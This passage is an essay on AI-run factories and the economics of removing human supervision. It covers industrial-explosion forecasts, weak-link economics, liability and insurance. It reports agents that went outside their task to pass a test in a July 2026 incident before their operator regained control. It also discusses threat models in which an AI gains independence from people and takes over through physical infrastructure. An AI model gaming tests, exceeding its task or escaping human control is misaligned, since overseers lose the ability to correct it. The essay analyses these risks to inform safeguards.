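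Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, presents much of the physical side of this case. It expects AI to direct human workers first, with fully automated factories following later. No single robot would have to copy itself, because a whole set of factories could make the machines, and the machines that make their parts. Forethought adds that many routes to an AI takeover go through AI control of new physical infrastructure. (How quickly robots could build more robots is a separate question.)

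The main objection is that real supply chains involve thousands of firms and a great deal of human work. The paint factory's temperature probe alone needs metal, insulation and electronics, and each supplier depends on others. If an independent AI needed 1,000 different industrial processes, and each had a 99 percent chance of running without people, the chance that all of them could run without people would be about 0.004 percent.

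That calculation assumes the obstacles are independent, which they probably aren't. A robot hand that could manage one fiddly repair could probably manage many others, so large parts of the chain might be automated at about the same time. The AI could also choose simpler designs, such as older kinds of chip.

Existing equipment would also give the AI some time. If 10 percent of a data centre's working servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about six and a half years. But a power station might run out of fuel in days or weeks, so the servers would be useful only if the AI had already automated their energy supply.

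Both sides also have to say what it means for an AI to depend on people. Luna, the AI that manages Andon Labs' shop, chose staff and suppliers through ordinary channels. An AI with enough money could employ thousands of firms without any of them knowing its aims, so it would need people's labour but not their agreement. But someone at any bank, power company or parts supplier it used could stop it if they found out what those aims were.

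The physical premises look far from true today. Robots still struggle with jobs such as packing soft bags, and no published trial shows a general AI agent running and maintaining a plant by itself. The premise about conflicting aims has had more support since July 2026, when hundreds of agents knowingly went outside their task, although they did so to pass a test. The same incident is some evidence against the last premise, because OpenAI regained control and locked the main model away.

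Maintenance would provide some of the best evidence about the physical premises. The argument would become much stronger if a group of machines ran for a year while diagnosing and repairing its own faults, including ones that nobody had prepared for. Researchers could also measure how much of its own equipment a group of factories can make:

closure = parts the factories make for themselves / parts they need

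Closure by weight can be misleading, because factories that made 99 percent of their parts by weight might still have to buy every chip and bearing. A better test would count the human hours in the whole supply chain. If a factory's working hours fell but those of its suppliers and repair firms rose, the human work would only have moved to other firms. The objection would also be stronger if robots kept improving at routine work but still needed people for rare faults.

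Evidence about an AI's aims has to come from different tests. Independent evaluators could give newer models impossible tasks and an easy way to break the rules, then measure how often the models stop and report the problem. If that rate rose steadily as models became more capable, including in tests they couldn't distinguish from real use, there would be less reason to worry about an AI acting on its own, even if factories no longer needed people.

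## The economic pressure to remove supervision

Operator drills, spare probes and order reviews make an AI-run plant safer, but they cost money, much of it for staff time. An owner who bought machines to save labour will see that cost in the accounts every month.

### One robot and one technician

A humanoid robot could pay for itself in six weeks, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article for the newsletter AI Frontiers. The robot costs $30,000 and does the work of a $30-an-hour employee around the clock:

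168 hours × $30 = $5,040 a week

$30,000 / $5,040 = 6.0 weeks

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are optimistic. Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) puts the current price of a humanoid in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the $30,000 figure assumes mass production. The calculation also leaves out installation, repairs and supervision. However, an employee costs more than the hourly wage, because the employer pays for benefits, breaks and management.

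Suppose the robot works at half a person's speed, and a $50-an-hour technician spends ten minutes of every hour helping it:

value of the work: 168 × $15 = $2,520 a week

technician: 168 × 10/60 × $50 = $1,400 a week

payback: $30,000 / ($2,520 − $1,400) = 27 weeks

Many factory investments take years to pay off, so a 27-week payback is still very good. But the technician's time now costs more than half of what the robot earns. At 18 minutes of help an hour, the technician would cost as much as the robot earns, and the robot would never pay for itself. The same problem led Nomagic's chief scientist to doubt robots that need help even once an hour.

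The 27-week figure also depends on the technician doing other useful work between calls. If the technician only looks after robots, three robots would take up half of the technician's time, leaving some to look for problems nobody has reported. But each robot would have to cover a third of the wage, or $16.67 an hour, and it produces only $15 of work an hour. The owner makes a small profit with four robots and a larger one with five, and so has a reason to keep adding robots until the technician has no time to look for unreported problems.

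Supervision also becomes a larger share of the total cost as robots get cheaper. The costs in the table combine the price of a robot, spread over five years, with the $72,800 a year spent on the technician's ten minutes an hour.

| Price of the robot | Robot's cost per year | Supervision as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $40,000 | 65% |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | 78% |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | 92% |
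| $13,500 | $2,700 | 96% |

The last price is what the Chinese company Unitree charges for a child-sized humanoid, which may not be able to do the job. For the owner of a $30,000 robot, halving the robot's price would save $3,000 a year, and halving the technician's time would save $36,400. Some of the labor saving could come from a robot that needs less help, but the owner could also get it by telling the technician to check less.

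### Downtime, nights and scarce staff

Downtime puts a second kind of pressure on supervisors. Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024) estimates that unplanned stops cost an average large plant $253 million a year. The average plant loses 326 hours a year, so each hour costs about $780,000.

Car factories raise that average considerably. An hour of downtime costs $2.3 million in a large car plant and $36,000 in a plant making everyday consumer goods, where the annual loss is just over $10 million. The estimates come from 181 online interviews, the most recent in March 2023. Siemens benefits from high estimates because it sells software that predicts breakdowns.

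Even at the low figure of $36,000 an hour, needless stops can make an owner impatient with a cautious operator. Siemens found that plants take 81 minutes on average to restart after an unplanned stop. A needless precautionary stop of that length would cost $48,600. An operator who stopped the line ten times a year and was right once would cost the owner about $437,000 in needless stops. The owner would see those losses in the accounts, but not what the prevented accident would have cost.

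Downtime can also be a reason to keep people. Restarting took only 49 minutes in 2019, and Siemens attributes part of the increase since then to the loss of skilled maintenance workers after the pandemic. If an owner cuts supervisors to save money, the remaining staff may take longer to repair stopped equipment.

Some owners can't hire the supervisors they want. *AI's Honest Path Forward* (2026), a contributed article in IndustryWeek, argues for using AI to make workers more effective because the skilled workforce is shrinking. The same shortage could instead push an owner to run a line with nobody qualified to watch it.

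Running at night matters even more to the payback calculation. A robot that worked only 40 hours a week would generate $1,200 a week, and Binder's payback period would grow from six weeks to 25. About three quarters of the robot's weekly value therefore comes from hours when a day-shift technician is at home. The owner can pay for night staff, accept long stoppages or let the AI handle more problems by itself.

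Speed has a similar effect. If a faster AI made ten times as many decisions at the paint factory's tank, checking them all properly would take 100 hours a day instead of ten. The owner would have to hire more operators, slow the AI down or stop requiring approval.

### Rivals who supervise less

An owner who resists these pressures may still have competitors who don't. Suppose several paint makers each sell a drum for $100 and spend $95 making it, including $2 for supervision. The first to drop supervision earns $7 a drum instead of $5, a 40 percent increase in profit. If others follow and competition pushes the price down to $98, the firms without supervision earn $5 a drum again, with more accidents than before, and a firm that kept its supervisors earns $3.

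Supervision also saves batches that the factory can sell, so no sensible owner would remove all of it. The owner is more likely to cut only the supervision that mainly protects the neighbours.

Suppose one such measure costs $400,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. An accident would do $200 million of harm, but the firm would bear only $30 million of it, and the rest would fall on workers, nearby residents and public services.

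benefit to the firm: 0.009 × $30 million = $270,000 a year

benefit to everyone: 0.009 × $200 million = $1.8 million a year

The measure is worth more than four times what it costs, but the firm still loses $130,000 a year by paying for it. Managers who count only the firm's own losses therefore have reason to cancel it, even if they are neither reckless nor ignorant.

### Forethought's three stages

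The pressure would be far stronger if robots could build more robots, because an owner or a country that waited would fall behind faster. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that the AI can watch each task and give advice as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

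| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Workers perform more like the best workers | About 2× |
| Firms run more like the best firms | About 3× |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | About 2× |
| Total | About 10× |

The exact product is 12, and the note rounds it down. The first two factors come from studies of how much workers and firms differ today. Multiplying them may count some gains twice, since good firms are productive partly because they have good workers. Good firms also tend to have better equipment, which advice alone can't supply. Even perfect instructions can't get more paint out of a tank that is already full. So tenfold looks high to me as a general estimate, though a badly run plant might gain a great deal.

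In the second stage, robots and automated factories replace the workers and make more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturers in 2022 had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines and added about $2.6 trillion of value (the note gives both figures in billions, evidently a slip):

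5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years for factories to produce their own value

Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, which gives roughly a year or less.

The second method is a payback calculation like Binder's. If an average worker's labour is worth $40,000 a year, a robot that worked three shifts and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for all these robots would lengthen the payback period to between one and two years, and free AI labour in design and management would shorten it to about one year. The note isn't entirely consistent, because its appendix puts the first doublings at "a few years".

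After that, growth speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three three months each:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

In theory, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit would have to slow the growth before then. The third stage, nanotechnology, would use machines small enough to build things atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar base their limit on the speed of growth on how fast animals multiply. Fruit flies can double in number in days, and rats in about six weeks.

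### What the authors and their critics said next

The forecast assumes plenty of AI labour as good as the best human experts, robots that can do any manual job, and owners who reinvest everything the machines produce. In a later Forethought discussion, a co-author pointed out that people now consume about 80 percent of output and reinvest 20 percent. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, or five years instead of one.

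The author also no longer describes days or weeks as an upper bound on speed, since engineers might outdo evolution, or nothing as simple as a fruit fly might be able to rebuild an economy. Most other respondents thought the forecast was too slow. David Manheim objected that it assumes workers' productivity follows a bell curve, and that the gain from AI direction could be much larger if a few workers are many times better than average. Davidson has not become more cautious overall. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill, includes the case for weekly doublings.

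Binder reached a similar first estimate with better data. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole set could grow if robots did all the work. With 2017 production methods, it would double about every year, or every 20 months if half the output went to consumers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026) shortens the doubling time to four to eight months by dropping offices and other things that only human workers need, and by using cheaper, less durable equipment. Binder is less sure of some of these changes than others.

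Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. In a simplified model from the same article, g is the growth rate, a is the rate without delays, and L is the delay in years before new equipment starts producing:

g = a × e^(−g × L)

If output would double every year without delays, a two-year delay makes it double every two years. Binder expects much shorter delays, because robots could build day and night, but he expects a slow start, since today's economy has few of the machines needed. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and about two years the second time.

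Near-term production figures are far smaller. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Current supplies of precision gears would allow about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would replace only a small share of them. But the estimate mostly leaves out robots that help to build robots, which the industrial explosion depends on.

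### Economists and weak links

Economists who expect slower growth mostly argue that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. In a simple case of their model, with two equally important tasks, output Y depends on the amounts of each task, A and B, as follows:

1/Y = 1/A + 1/B

If A and B are both 2, output is 1. If machines raise A a hundredfold, to 200, output rises only to 1.98. Output can't pass 2 unless B also increases, however much A grows.

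Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller version of the model to US history. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. To measure past automation, they used a ChatGPT research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call heroic.

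Binder answers that people freed from the automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the last tasks too. This argument is persuasive for tasks that most people can learn, but weaker for a job that needs ten years' experience with one kind of reactor. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human work would remain essential, however much computing power there was, only if at least one indispensable physical task were impossible to automate at any cost. Few physical tasks seem impossible to automate, but many could remain expensive to automate for decades.

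Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, so economists can accept Binder's conclusion and still doubt that full automation is near. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest case, mainly because the blogger expects automation sooner. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Grilo argues that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is, which is probably the fairest criticism of Binder.

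Even a small chance of such growth matters for supervision. A plant that spends six months on a safety trial ends up about 1 percent behind a rival that skipped it if output grows 2.5 percent a year, but 29 percent behind if output doubles every year. Governments would also face this pressure, because at the faster rate a two-year lead would mean four times the production, including of weapons. Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-out but not stop it, since factories could move to wherever the rules were loosest.

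Because of weak links, the dangers may also arrive before the large economic gains. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that those gains need nearly every link to improve, but someone can do great harm by breaking just one.

### Liability and insurance

Liability is the most direct of several things that slow owners down, because it makes a firm pay for harm to others. If the paint maker in the earlier example had to pay the full $200 million after an accident, the $400,000 safety measure would be worth buying.

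But a firm can't pay more than it has. If the paint maker is worth $30 million, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear most of the loss, even if they win in court. Victims also have to show who caused the harm, which could be difficult when the owner, the AI company, the robot maker and the firm that connected their systems all blame one another. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes part of this easier by treating software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving negligence. It doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so a neighbouring factory would have to claim under a different law.

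Compulsory insurance could deal with the bankruptcy problem. For $200 million of cover, a premium that matched the risk would be:

without the safety measure: 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million a year

with it: 0.001 × $200 million = $200,000 a year

The owner would save $1.8 million in premiums by spending $400,000. The owner would get that saving only if the insurer could tell the two plants apart. Claims records won't be enough, because by the 3/T rule an insurer would need 3,000 accident-free plant-years to be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 a year. It would have to inspect the shutdown systems and test the operators. Insurers also rely on accidents happening at different times, but a faulty update to an AI used in 500 plants could produce 500 claims in a week. Some insurers might refuse to cover AI-run plants, or limit coverage to far less than the possible harm.

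### Old equipment and slow adoption

Equipment that lasts for decades slows every kind of automation. If a factory replaces its machines every 20 years on average, only about a quarter will be new after five years. This effect would weaken in an industrial explosion, since nobody would want a machine built to last 30 years in an economy that doubled every year.

Connecting old machines to an AI is also expensive. If integration cost $200,000 per robot, Binder's payback time would rise from 6 weeks to 46, and the half-speed robot with a technician would take about four years to pay for itself. Standards such as the Model Hardware Standard are meant to reduce this cost, and the eight hours of driver work at Carnegie Mellon suggest that they can.

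Adoption figures are hard to compare. A 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte found that 29 percent of manufacturers used AI across a plant or a network of plants. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *Physical AI now mainstream as manufacturers scale AI implementation* (2026) reported on a study of AI in factories and warehouses. *AI Arrived on the Factory Floor Before the Foundation Did* (Nieuwland, 2026), published the same month, argued that new manufacturing data don't support the headlines about rapid change. In October, Automation World's *Schneider Electric Data Shows U.S. CPG Manufacturers Lead Global AI Adoption* (2026) reported that American makers of consumer goods and medical products were ahead of their peers abroad, but the data came from Schneider Electric, which sells automation.

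"Using AI" can mean anything from a camera that checks labels to an agent that changes set points, so these surveys are poor evidence of how much authority AI has. Robot production is easier to count. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 570,000 robotic arms were produced in 2025, and at the recent pace annual production would take eight years to double. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but most buyers want them for research or marketing.

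### Which uses the brakes slow down

A good safeguard would slow the removal of supervision from an AI that controls a chemical reactor, but not from one that schedules cleaning. Most existing safeguards are less selective.

| Brake | Where it is strongest | Does it single out dangerous uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm that victims can trace to an owner able to pay | Partly, but it is weakest for the largest disasters |
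| Insurance | Plants that insurers consider risky | Yes, if premiums follow the real risk, which is hard to measure |
| Long-lived equipment | Refineries, chemical plants and other costly sites | Only by coincidence |
| Integration cost | Small firms and old machines | No |
| Slow adoption | Firms with few engineers | No |

The cost of integrating the AI can also reduce safety. An owner who has overspent on connecting it may be tempted to avoid the further expense of installing a second temperature probe and a separate shutdown controller, and has more reason to cut staff to recover the money.

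The unselective brakes are also the most likely to weaken, as owners replace old machines and AI gets better at writing drivers. Keeping supervision in place would then depend more on liability, insurance and safety law. Of these, insurance probably has the most room to improve, because insurers could require unannounced operator drills and charge less to plants that passed. That would give an owner a financial reason to keep the night-shift operator, even if the tank had run for years without needing one.
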